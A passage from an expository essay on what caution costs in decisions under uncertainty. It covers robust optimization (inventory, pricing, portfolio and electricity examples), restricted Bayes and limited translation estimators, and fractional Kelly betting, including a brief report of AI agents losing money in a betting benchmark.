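| Mean plus CVaR (95%) | CVaR − mean | 31.8 | 16.6 |
| Budgeted | mean − lowest cost | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The rows can't be compared because ε means something different in each. All four measures favour the policy here, but they needn't agree. The budgeted measure reflects the good side of the distribution. A small budgeted set takes probability from the best outcome and shares it among all the others in proportion, so the damage depends on how far the best outcome lies below the mean. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) warned in *Worst-Case Sensitivity* that controlling this measure could lengthen the bad tail.

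### An inventory example

Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the danger with a shop that buys an item for 2 and sells it for 10. Unsold items are worthless, and the shop loses 4 for every unit of demand it can't meet. The nominal model is a sample of 100 simulated demands, most from a population with a mean of 10 but about one in ten from a population with a mean of 100. The order with the best mean outcome is 24 units. A chi-squared uncertainty set of size 1.7 raises the order to 44, and a budgeted set of size 0.45 lowers it to 18.

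The cost function shows why the two robust orders lie on opposite sides of the nominal one. (Negative costs are profits.)

| Order | Cost if demand is 5 | Cost if demand equals the order | Cost if demand is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (budgeted) | −14 | −144 | 984 |
| 24 (nominal) | −2 | −192 | 912 |
| 44 (chi-squared) | 38 | −352 | 672 |

The largest losses come from rare surges in demand that the shop can't meet. A larger order reduces those losses, which lowers the standard deviation, but it leaves more unsold stock on ordinary days. The budgeted set leads to a smaller order because ordering less brings the best possible result closer to the mean, although it also increases the losses from a surge. The "robust" order of 18 is less robust than the nominal order by the chi-squared measure.

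The Wasserstein distance measures how far the demand figures must move to turn one distribution into another. When this distance defines the set, the sensitivity is 10 for every order between the lowest and highest demand in the sample, so the shop has no reason to change its order over a large range of set sizes.

On the chi-squared frontier, a set of size 0.114 lowers sensitivity from 211 to 190 and raises the expected cost from −13.2 to −10.3, so the shop gives up 2.9 in average profit if the nominal model is right. Under the most damaging distribution in the set, the cautious order has an expected cost of about 54, compared with about 58 for the nominal order. Further along the frontier, each reduction in sensitivity costs much more. An order of 44 lowers sensitivity to 186 and raises the expected cost to −3.3, so the last 4 points of sensitivity cost the shop another 7.0 in average profit.

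When the frontier is this steep, changing the contract with the supplier may work better than changing the order size. Gotoh and colleagues consider a return contract under which the supplier pays 0.75 for each unsold item in exchange for a fee. If the fee equals the average payment, the mean doesn't change. At an order of 44, the expected cost is still −3.3, but sensitivity falls from 186 to 178, and the whole frontier becomes flatter. A real supplier would probably charge more than the average payment, which would make the mean worse at every point on the frontier.

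The contract reduces the standard deviation because it brings in money when sales are low. In a surge, the shop has no unsold items, so the contract pays nothing, but the shop has still paid the fee. The contract therefore makes the largest loss slightly worse while improving the chi-squared measure.

In a second 2026 paper, *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim split sensitivity into two parts. They consider a decision-maker who could be wrong about the probability distribution for an unknown parameter (the posterior) or about how results vary once the parameter is known (the likelihood). With chi-squared sets, posterior sensitivity is √2 times the standard deviation of the mean cost across possible parameter values. Likelihood sensitivity is √2 times the average standard deviation of the cost when the parameter is fixed.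 Posterior sensitivity disappears as data reveal the parameter's value, but likelihood sensitivity generally doesn't.

In their example, a seller charging a price p expects to sell 5 − 0.5p units, with a standard deviation of 3. Average revenue is highest at a price of 5, where it is 12.50. Likelihood sensitivity at that price is √2 × 3 × 5, or 21.2, no matter how well the seller knows the average demand at each price. Cutting the price to 4 would lower the sensitivity to 17.0 and average revenue to 12.

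### Why a percentage is not enough

The shop's loss of 2.9 is 22% of its average profit of 13.2. This percentage is large mainly because the average is close to zero compared with the range of the shop's results, from profits of nearly 200 to losses of several hundred. If the shop also paid a fixed rent of 12, its average profit would be 1.2 and the same loss would be about 240% of it. If it had a fixed income of 100 from elsewhere, the loss would be under 3%. Neither change would affect the sensitivity of any order or the choice between orders. Reporting the levels of the mean and the tail measure before and after adding caution is more informative than reporting the percentage.

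The price of caution is also hard to interpret without the tail measure that caution is supposed to improve. In another experiment, Bertsimas and Sim built portfolios from 150 stocks with independent returns, and the stocks with higher average returns were riskier. With a budget of 20 to 40, the investor held all 150 stocks and earned 16.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. With a slightly larger budget, the investor held only the safest stock, as under full protection. The average return fell to 15.0% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

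Whether the investor gained anything by giving up those 1.8 points depends on how risk is measured. The more cautious portfolio, a single stock, had a higher standard deviation than the diversified one, and its lowest return in 10,000 simulations was only slightly better, at 12.7% rather than 12.5%. But if every stock took its lowest possible value at once, the diversified portfolio would return about 1.4%, while the single stock would still return 12.7%. Such a collapse is practically impossible if returns are independent, so only an investor who doubts their independence has much reason to give up return to protect against it.

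The model used to calculate the mean also affects whether caution appears to worsen results. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) compared portfolios of ten assets using 300 months of past returns, plotting the average return against the probability of losing money. An exact method that treated the past data as the true distribution gave the best trade-off, but its chance of loss was at most 2–3% lower than that of the robust methods. When the researchers altered each past return at random by up to 2% and scored the same portfolios again, at least one robust method beat the exact one at every return level they tested. They ran only one such trial but describe the result as typical.

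The tail measure can depend just as heavily on the model, as when the uninsured flood firm's CVaR doubled under the hydrologists' corrected odds.

An electricity study shows how far apart different measures of protection can be. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) applies Bertsimas and Sim's method to a local body in California that buys power for its customers and sells any surplus. The budget is the share of future market prices that may turn out badly. The researchers put the price of robustness, measured as the increase in planned cost, at about 15% for the largest budgets. They then tested three plans on up to 157 possible price paths, with these results in billions of dollars:

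| Budget | Cost at nominal prices | Mean cost | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 8% | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The more cautious plans cost more on average and also in the worst 5% of cases. They include less solar capacity, so they earn less from selling surplus power. They do reduce the gap between CVaR and the cost at nominal prices, from 1.3% of the nominal cost to 0.6% and then to −0.8%. The study counts the first reduction as removing about half of the unprotected plan's exposure. A smaller gap is useful to a manager whose main worry is going over budget, but customers would pay more in both good and bad years.

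## Why can a little caution be cheap?

A little caution can reduce risk with little loss in the mean outcome, because the mean barely changes near the decision that maximizes it. The seller in the earlier example sells 5 − 0.5p units on average at a price of p, so average revenue is highest at a price of 5. The standard deviation of revenue is 3p, so a small price cut from 5 reduces it while barely lowering average revenue.

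| Price | Average revenue | Standard deviation | Average given up | Standard deviation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 12.50 | 15.0 | – | – |
| 4.90 | 12.495 | 14.7 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 4.50 | 12.375 | 13.5 | 1% | 10% |
| 4.00 | 12.00 | 12.0 | 4% | 20% |
| 3.00 | 10.50 | 9.0 | 16% | 40% |

The share of average revenue the seller loses is the square of the share of standard deviation removed. Removing the first 10% of the standard deviation costs the seller 1% of average revenue, but going from 20% to 40% raises the loss from 4% to 16%.

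The same pattern appears in many other problems. If the mean had a slope at the best decision, a small step uphill would improve it, so the decision wouldn't be the best. The slope there must be zero, and only the curvature matters for small moves. A tail measure usually has no reason to be flat at the same point. For a small move h in the cautious direction,

mean given up ≈ ½ch²

tail improvement ≈ bh,

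where c is the curvature of the mean and b is the slope of the tail measure. Each unit of tail improvement therefore costs about ch/2b, which shrinks to zero as the move gets smaller.

### Kinks, corners and large moves

The argument holds only if the decision can change in small steps, the mean outcome is smooth at its peak, and the tail measure is still improving at that point. Many real decisions don't meet all three conditions.

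Suppose a baker makes loaves for 1 each and sells them for 3. Demand is 100 loaves with 60% probability and 50 loaves with 40% probability. Baking 100 loaves gives the highest average profit, 140, but earns only 50 when demand is low. Each loaf fewer, down to 50, lowers average profit by 0.80 and raises the low-demand profit by 1. Even the first reduction costs 0.80 because average profit rises in a straight line from 50 to 100 loaves and falls in a straight line beyond that. If demand could take any value in a continuous range, the peak would be rounded, and baking one loaf fewer than the best batch would barely lower average profit.

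The flood firm's problem is different because its best option for the mean, buying no cover, is at the edge of what it can choose, where the mean needn't be flat. Its policy raises the mean loss by $1,200 a year and lowers the 95% CVaR by $14,000. If the insurer sold a tenth of the cover for a tenth of the premium, the mean loss would rise by $120 and CVaR would fall by $1,400, which is the same ratio.

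A single yes-or-no choice has no small step at all, but a rule for making many such choices may have one. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with risks between 0 and 2%, the best rule approved every action with a risk below 1%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.9% reduces the net value from 2,500 to 2,475, a loss of 1%, and reduces the expected number of harms from 25 to about 20, a fall of 19%. The rejected actions were all close to breaking even. (As before, the net value already counts these harms.)

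For large moves, the approximation no longer holds and the price can rise steeply, as it did for the shop with surging demand.

### Robust decisions learned from data

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a version of the flat-optimum result for decisions based on a sample. Their decision-maker chooses the option with the best worst-case mean reward, where distributions are penalized for differing from the data. A parameter δ sets the amount of caution. When δ is zero, the decision-maker treats the sample as the true distribution. Raising δ weakens the penalty, so the worst case can be a more damaging distribution.

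The theorem assumes that the reward is smooth and strictly concave in the decision, meaning that its graph always curves downwards. For small δ and a standard scaling of the penalty, the worst-case reward is then close to the mean minus δ/2 times the variance. Raising δ moves the decision by an amount proportional to δ, so in a large sample

mean reward given up ≈ ½Kδ²

variance removed ≈ 2Kδ.

K depends on the problem. It is zero if a small change in the decision leaves the variance unchanged, in which case a little caution achieves nothing. Otherwise, dividing one line by the other cancels K, so each unit of variance removed lowers the mean reward by about δ/4. With only n observations, the mean can also rise or fall by an amount of order δ/n. This sampling effect sometimes lets a robust or optimistic decision beat the nominal one.

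Gotoh and colleagues tested the idea on a portfolio of ten industries, using 50 months of returns and resampling the data to estimate average results. No amount of robustness raised the investor's expected utility, but a δ of 3 lowered it by only 0.07% and cut the variance of utility by 42%. When they fitted a model to breast cancer data, a δ of 0.2 improved the average fit by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%, while a δ of 0.4 left the average about the same and cut the variance by almost 40%.

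The portfolio's 0.07% loss in utility is larger than it sounds. Utility in this experiment is −e^(−R), where R is the monthly return. If R is a fraction such as 0.01, utility stays close to −1, so the loss is equivalent to about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 points a year. Many investors would accept that for a 42% cut in variance, but some wouldn't.

The experiments also show that a standard setting can easily go beyond the range where caution reduces the mean outcome only slightly. Researchers often choose an uncertainty set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio problem, these levels corresponded to δ values of 55, 58 and 63, whereas the estimated frontier suggested a value between 2 and 5. In tests on three later periods of 50 months, the high-confidence portfolios had low variance but much lower expected utility.

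Choosing δ by the mean alone would select zero for the portfolio and forgo the reduction in variance. The mean also barely changes as the estimates lean toward optimism, although Gotoh and colleagues later showed that sensitivity rises in proportion to that lean. An analyst who looks only at average results may therefore hardly notice that a decision has become less robust.

### Capping the risk of an estimator

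Statisticians studied a similar trade-off long before this work. An estimator's risk is its average loss for a given true value, so it may be low for some true values and high for others. A Bayes estimator has the lowest average risk under a chosen prior distribution, and a minimax estimator has the lowest maximum risk. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a compromise called a restricted Bayes solution, which minimizes average risk while keeping the maximum risk within a chosen distance of the minimax level.

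Estimating a proportion shows what such a compromise can achieve. Suppose a statistician sees X successes in 100 independent trials and estimates the chance of success, p, under squared-error loss. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the Bayes estimator is (X + 1)/102, as if the statistician had seen one extra success and one extra failure. The minimax estimator is (X + 5)/110, which adds five of each. After 10 successes, the Bayes estimate is 10.8% and the minimax estimate is 13.6%.

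Adding a successes and a failures gives a risk of

[100p(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)²] ÷ (100 + 2a)².

The first term comes from chance variation in X, and the second from the pull towards one half. For values of a from 1 to 5, the average and maximum risks are:

| Successes and failures added | Average risk | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each (Bayes) | 0.00163 | 0.00240 |
| 2 of each | 0.00166 | 0.00231 |
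| 3 of each | 0.00175 | 0.00222 |
| 4 of each | 0.00189 | 0.00214 |
| 5 of each (minimax) | 0.00207 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimator lowers the maximum risk by 14% and raises the average risk by 26%. Adding two successes and two failures to the data achieves 27% of that reduction with 7% of the increase, and adding three of each achieves 53% of the reduction with 27% of the increase. Going from four to five provides 23% of the reduction and accounts for 42% of the increase. These in-between estimators aren't necessarily the best ones under each cap on maximum risk, so a restricted Bayes solution does at least as well.

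### Limiting how far an estimate moves

People who estimate many similar quantities at once often pull each estimate towards the group average. This lowers the total error but can badly misjudge an unusual member of the group. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Stein's estimator, which uses this method, moved each figure about 79% of the way to the group average and cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. But it lowered the estimate for Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, from .400 to .290, and he went on to hit .346.

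For an individual player, the risk of Stein's estimator can reach 4.60 times that of using his own early average. In 1971, Efron and Morris suggested rules that avoid this by compromising between the two. Their limited translation estimators move each estimate towards the group average but cap how far it can move. In the baseball example, a cap of about 0.68 standard deviations reduces the maximum risk from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the expected savings from Stein's estimator. With this cap, Clemente's estimate becomes .351.

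The cap didn't reduce the largest error that season. Thurman Munson hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 afterwards. Stein's estimator missed his later average by 1.08 standard deviations, and the capped version missed it by 1.49 because the cap kept the estimate too close to his poor early average. The cap limits the expected error for any true batting average, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller worst error in one set of data. A looser cap, designed to keep 90% of the expected savings, happened to give a lower total error than Stein's estimator.

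*Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) derives a formula that explains why so much of the average gain remains. If an estimator applies the same fraction ρ of the full pull to every estimate, the share of the gain lost is (1 − ρ)². Withholding a tenth of the pull loses 1% of the gain, and withholding half loses 25%. The same arithmetic makes half-Kelly betting attractive. Limited translation applies the full pull to most estimates and withholds part of it only from outlying ones. The share lost is then a weighted average of (1 − ρ)², with extra weight on the outliers.

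### What the cap costs when the prior is right

Restricted Bayes solutions were long considered too messy to use, but Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, compute them with modern optimization software. They use an equivalent form of the problem, in which the prior is right with probability 1 − ε and any other distribution may apply with probability ε. The estimator then minimizes

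(1 − ε) × average risk + ε × maximum risk.

In one test, the true values and the measurement errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Using each observation unchanged gives a mean squared error of 1. The Bayes estimator halves every observation, which reduces the error to 0.50, but its risk grows without limit as the true value moves away from zero. An approximate version of the restricted solution, which Koenker and Gu name after the statistician Peter Huber, is exactly a limited translation estimator in this case. It halves each observation but never moves it by more than a set distance k, and its maximum risk is 1 + k².

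| ε | Largest move k | Mean squared error if the prior is right | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes) | no limit | 0.50 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Observation unchanged | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Limiting the move to about one standard deviation raises the average error by 0.03 and lowers the maximum risk from unlimited to about 2. Reducing the maximum risk from 1.37 to 1.15 raises the average error by another 0.09. The errors come from simulations with 1,000 observations, and the maximum risks come from the formula.

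*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a statistician who is unsure whether to trust a simpler model. Ignoring the simpler model gives a risk of 1 in every case. A limited translation estimator with a cap of 0.502 has a risk of 0.42 if the simpler model is exactly right, and never more than 1.252.

Caution increases the average error more when the prior is very informative. In another of Koenker and Gu's tests, every true value is either −2 or 2, and the Bayes estimator has a mean squared error of 0.27. With ε at 0.2, the restricted solution limits the maximum risk to about 1.67, but its mean squared error is 0.41, about 50% higher than the Bayes estimator's. The Huber version has the same maximum risk but an error of 0.48. It protects against any distribution of the observations, including some that no set of true values could produce, and that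 extra protection is of no use here.

Analysts often have to estimate the prior from the same data, an approach called empirical Bayes. A little caution may then add almost no error. With normal true values, setting ε to 0.05 raised the error from 0.565 to 0.567 with 100 observations, and from 0.510 to 0.531 with 1,000. A prior estimated from a small sample is already unreliable, so departing from it adds less error.

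### A trusted prior and a correct range

All these averages depend on the prior. In the proportion example, the minimax estimator has 26% more average risk than the Bayes estimator if every value of p is equally likely, but its risk is lower whenever p lies between about 31% and 69%. If most of the proportions a statistician meets are in that range, the cautious minimax estimator can also have the lower average risk. If most are close to zero, the minimax estimator's average risk could be more than 20 times that of the Bayes estimator.

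The maximum risk depends on the range of possibilities that the statistician allows. Koenker and Gu discuss a case in which the true value must lie between −1 and 1 and the prior puts half its weight on each end. The Bayes estimator then has a maximum risk of 0.45, and no estimator has a lower one, so a cap on the maximum risk would not increase the average risk. But this estimator never gives an estimate above 1. If the true value were 3, its risk would be about 4, nearly nine times the maximum calculated for the range from −1 to 1.

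A cap on risk also relies on a correct model of measurement error. Koenker and Gu tested this with true values that were 0 in 90% of cases and 3 in the rest. When a fifth of the measurement errors had three times the usual standard deviation, an estimator that assumed normal errors had a mean squared error of 0.96, compared with 0.66 for one that allowed for occasional large errors. When the errors were normal, allowing for large ones raised the mean squared error from 0.35 to 0.42.

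The two kinds of caution move the estimate for an extreme observation in opposite directions. An analyst who doubts the prior keeps the estimate closer to the observation, since the true value may really be unusual, while one who doubts the measurements pulls it further towards the group, since the observation may be a mistake.

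## What does caution cost when gains and losses compound?

When gains and losses compound, the policy with the highest mean outcome can end in ruin almost every time. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 53% of the time. A gambler who bets on heads wins or loses the amount staked. Each bet gains 6% of the stake on average, so a larger stake always gives a higher mean. A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten tosses has a 1 in 572 chance of finishing with 1,024 times the starting sum, and otherwise finishes with nothing. The mean is 1.79 times the starting sum, the highest any policy can achieve. But the chance of ruin after n tosses is 1 − 0.53ⁿ, which quickly approaches 1.

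### The stake that grows fastest

Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the average growth in log wealth per bet is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f),

where p is the chance of winning and q = 1 − p. Over a long series of bets, the actual growth rate settles near g(f). The slope of g is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p − q. If a winning bet pays b for each unit staked, the same calculation gives

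f* = (bp − q)/b.

John Kelly proposed this rule in 1956, and gamblers call f* the Kelly fraction. For the 53% coin it is 6%. Starting with 1 unit of wealth, these are the results after 1,000 bets:

| Stake | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 6% (Kelly) | 36 | 6.1 |
| 12% | 1,305 | 0.98 |
| 24% | 1.6 million | 0.0000003 |
| 100% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0 |

Mean wealth keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky sequences produce very large gains. Median wealth peaks at the Kelly stake. At stakes above about 12%, the growth rate g is negative and wealth falls towards zero almost surely, even though every bet is favourable.

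A gambler who stakes 6% of their wealth on each bet instead of everything gives up an enormous amount of mean wealth, but practically nobody who staked everything would ever collect the difference. Betting theorists therefore usually measure the cost of caution as a loss of growth rate, the mean change in log wealth per bet.

### What a smaller stake gives up

For small stakes there is a simple approximation. If X is the profit per unit staked, ln(1 + fX) is close to fX − f²X²/2. When X has a mean m that is small compared with its standard deviation s, this gives

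g(f) ≈ fm − f²s²/2.

The best stake is then f* = m/s², which gives a growth rate of m²/(2s²). A gambler who stakes c times f* gets 2c − c² of the best growth rate, the same quadratic as in the threshold model with c = 1/k.

The risk of a large loss falls much faster. Log wealth moves like a random walk with an upward drift, and the chance that such a walk ever falls a distance d below its starting point is e^(−2d × drift/variance). Here the drift is (m²/s²)(c − c²/2) and the variance is c²m²/s², so twice the drift divided by the variance is 2/c − 1. Falling to a share x of starting wealth means falling a distance of −ln x, so

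chance of ever falling to x = x^(2/c − 1).

| Share of Kelly stake, c | Growth rate kept | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 31% | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0 | certain | certain |

Compared with staking the full Kelly amount, staking half of it reduces the growth rate by a quarter and cuts the chance that capital ever falls to half its starting value from 50% to 12.5%. Staking one and a half times the Kelly amount reduces growth just as much but raises that chance to 79%. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred something near half Kelly.

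A quarter of the growth rate can become much more than a quarter of final wealth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14% of the stake, starting from 1,000 and repeated 1,000 times:

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
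| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Runs ending at 500 or less | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Runs ending above 100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

The typical half-Kelly bettor finished with less than half as much as the typical full-Kelly bettor. This is about what the formula predicts. If full Kelly multiplies the starting sum by 17.3, half Kelly should multiply it by 17.3 to the power 0.75, which is 8.5.

### When the odds are wrong

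All these figures are for a gambler who knows the chance of winning. Suppose the true edge is 6% but the gambler has to estimate it. Small overestimates and underestimates of the same size reduce growth about equally. An estimate of either 3% or 9%, for example, reduces it by a quarter. The higher estimate is still more dangerous, because it leads the gambler to bet one and a half times the Kelly stake.

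With larger errors, the growth rates differ too. A gambler who underestimates the edge by 9 percentage points sees no advantage and doesn't bet, so growth is zero. One who overestimates it by 9 points bets 15% of their wealth each time and typically loses about 0.23% of it per bet, even though the coin is favourable. Lowering the estimate can therefore raise realized growth.

It can do so even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose the gambler's estimate has a standard error τ, and the stake is k times the estimate, placed on tails if the estimate is negative. The average growth rate for a coin with true edge m is approximately

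km² − k²(m² + τ²)/2.

If τ is as large as the edge, which is roughly what 280 past tosses would give for the 53% coin, full Kelly stakes (k = 1) produce no growth on average. Half stakes produce half the growth available to someone who knows the edge. A gambler who sits out instead of backing tails gets 24% of the available growth with full stakes and 60% with half stakes.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that stakes should shrink when the win probability is an estimate. In their simulations and on tennis betting data, shrunken stakes did better than raw Kelly stakes. *Kelly Betting on Horse Races with Uncertainty in Probability Estimates* (2018) extends the idea to races with many runners and also finds better returns, though only on simulated data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Never Go Full Kelly* points out that the right reduction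 depends on how uncertain the estimate is. A fixed rule such as half Kelly will therefore often be too cautious or not cautious enough.

If growth is the only aim, uncertainty about the odds is not in itself a reason to stake less, because the growth formula is linear in p and only the best estimate of p matters. A gambler who thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 50% or a 56% chance of heads has a best estimate of 53% and should stake the full 6%. Shrinking helps when the starting figure is a raw estimate that ignores prior knowledge, which is the same fault that Smith and Winkler correct with a prior.

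*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives an exact connection between staking a fraction of Kelly and shrinking the estimate. If true edges vary around zero with variance V, and the estimate's error has variance τ², the best fraction of Kelly to stake on a raw estimate is V/(V + τ²). Bayes' rule shrinks the estimate by the same factor. When V and τ² are equal, a raw estimate of 6% becomes a best estimate of 3%, so half Kelly on the raw estimate is the same bet as full Kelly on the shrunken one. A gambler who shrinks the estimate and then halves the stake bets 1.5% and gives up a quarter of the growth. In online research notes, Steven Morse derives a similar equivalence for a bettor who averages a personal estimate with the probability implied by the bookmaker's odds. The fraction of Kelly to stake equals the weight on the personal estimate.

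However, these safety figures are unreliable when the odds are uncertain. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 50% or a 56% chance of heads, and the gambler never revises the average estimate of 53%. Half Kelly is then a 3% stake, and the formula for a known 53% coin gives a 12.5% chance that wealth ever halves. But if the coin is fair, wealth will eventually halve at any fixed stake, so the true chance is just over 50%. Half Kelly protects well against bad luck when the odds are known, but it gives no lasting protection if the edge doesn't exist.

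A robust bettor maximizes the worst-case growth rate over a set of possible probabilities. Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, apply this form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to an invented race with 20 horses and bets on which two will take the first two places. They let the probability of each of the 190 possible pairs vary by up to 26% of its nominal value.

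| | Kelly bets | Robust bets |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per race at the nominal odds | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Growth per race at the worst odds | −2.2% | 0.7% |

With a differently shaped uncertainty set, the robust bets grew the bettor's wealth by 0.4% in the worst case. They give up about half the nominal growth but still make money under the most damaging odds in the set. If the true odds were either the nominal odds or the odds that are worst for the Kelly bets, the robust bets would have the better average growth once the bad odds had a probability of about 42%, or perhaps lower. Because Sun and Boyd chose the size of each set so that the Kelly bettor would lose 2.2%, the example doesn't show how often real odds are that far off.

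There is less evidence from real betting. In 1994, Thorp tested a sports betting system with a bankroll of $50,000 and conservative estimates of its edge. It made $123,000 in 101 days, against an expected $89,000, but we can't separate the benefit of caution from luck with one successful run. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) still describes the loss from estimation error as an open issue. In its simple market model, whether an ordinary Kelly portfolio or one with options does better depends on the error, but a suitable mix of two Kelly portfolios is robust in the long run.

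*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents bet on matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. All five models, all from early 2026, lost money on average. Their average losses ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs lost everything. Poor staking made the losses worse. In 7 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it, and one run ended when the agent accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

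The main cause, though, was that the agents' probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers'. At fair odds, a Kelly bettor's growth rate equals the error in the market's probabilities minus the error in the bettor's own, both measured by a standard distance between distributions. Smaller stakes can make a less accurate bettor profitable only if the bettor's estimates contain information missing from the odds, and here that information also had to be worth more than the bookmakers' margin of about 5%.

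### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics of Kelly betting but denied that it determines how much people should bet. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he granted that someone who maximizes mean log wealth will, with a probability approaching certainty, end up ahead of someone with Samuelson's own tastes for risk, but he saw no reason to give up those tastes. Maximizing growth is the same as maximizing expected utility only for people whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

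Suppose a gambler's utility from wealth w is −1/w, so that each successive halving hurts twice as much as the one before. After one full Kelly bet on the 53% coin, the average of 1/w is

0.53/1.06 + 0.47/0.94 = 1,

exactly what it would be without betting. The bets are independent, so the average is still 1 after a thousand bets or a million. This gambler is indifferent between full Kelly and never betting at all, even though full Kelly almost surely leads to great wealth in the end. The best stake for this gambler is about 3%, or half Kelly, however long the game lasts.

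Rare sequences with very heavy losses account for the difference. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) prove that such sequences can dominate expected utility over long horizons even as their probability shrinks to zero. They study investors who view a gamble over a given percentage of their wealth the same way however wealthy they are. Over a long horizon, such an investor chooses the Kelly portfolio for distorted odds, which are pessimistic if the investor is more risk-averse than someone with log utility and optimistic if less so. The 3% stake is the Kelly stake for a coin with a 51.5% chance of heads, so a gambler who knows that the chance is 53% can bet exactly like one who estimates it at 51.5%.

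Ziemba, a longtime advocate of Kelly betting, concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct and illustrates one of them with the run that fell from 1,000 to 18. Drawing on the economist Harry Markowitz, he defends the Kelly rule as a description of what happens to typical wealth. With probability one, the Kelly investor eventually moves permanently ahead of an investor who keeps to a different fixed portfolio. Markowitz thought it reasonable to call this doing better in the long run, but he didn't conclude that an investor with a finite life should follow the Kelly rule.

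A gambler who bets the Kelly stake may take a long time to pull ahead of one who bets less. For even-money bets on a coin that wins 51% of the time, the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. Thorp's figures imply that after 10,000 tosses, a gambler staking 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1% on the same tosses. It takes 160,000 tosses for that chance to reach 98%.

In *The Time Resolution of the St Petersburg Paradox*, Peters (2011) defends the logarithm without appealing to utility. He argues that it gives the growth rate one person experiences over time when gains multiply. *Ergodicity-Breaking Reveals Time Optimal Decision Making in Humans* (2021) found that people's choices were close to log utility when gains and losses multiplied wealth and closer to linear utility when they added to it. These results help explain why many people find growth a natural goal,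 but they don't show that the gambler with utility −1/w is making a mistake.

### Ruin that a smaller stake can't prevent

In the coin game, a gambler who always bets less than their full wealth never reaches exactly zero. Thorp therefore redefines ruin as wealth falling below any positive level, however small, and staying there in the long run. A Kelly bettor on the 53% coin who has lost 90% has the same edge and growth rate as before, and would typically need about 1,280 bets to recover. In practice, a minimum bet can end the game before the bettor recovers.

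Sudden losses can also wipe out an investor who has borrowed to invest. Thorp calculates a Kelly fraction of 6.22 for shares in Berkshire Hathaway, which means holding shares worth more than six times the investor's own capital. The calculation assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor can adjust the position continuously. But in October 1987, the US stock market fell 23% in a day, and a fall of that size would have cost such an investor 143% of their capital. An investor holding shares worth twice their capital would have survived a fall of that size with a 46% loss.

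Betting less doesn't protect a gambler from a catastrophe that takes everything regardless of the stake. If every round of the coin game also carries a 0.1% chance of such an event, every gambler has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The Kelly rule also fails to rank the stakes, because any chance of ending with nothing makes mean log wealth equal to minus infinity.

If a gambler plans to stop at a target, staking less can even raise the risk of catastrophe, because reaching the target takes more rounds. On the 53% coin, doubling one's money typically takes about 385 bets at full Kelly and 513 at half Kelly. The chance of surviving that many rounds is 68% at full Kelly and 60% at half Kelly. To reduce this risk, the gambler has to make the catastrophe less likely in each round or play fewer rounds.

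## Should caution go into the probability estimate or into the decision rule?

Caution usually does less damage in the decision rule than in the probability estimate. When a regulator overstates a risk, it is hard to see how much protection the public is paying for or to compare one danger with another. The regulator can instead start from the best estimate and still demand a wide margin of safety, whose size everyone can see. The case for cautious estimates is strongest when assessors have left out part of the danger, or when they would otherwise report the most likely value and ignore the tail.

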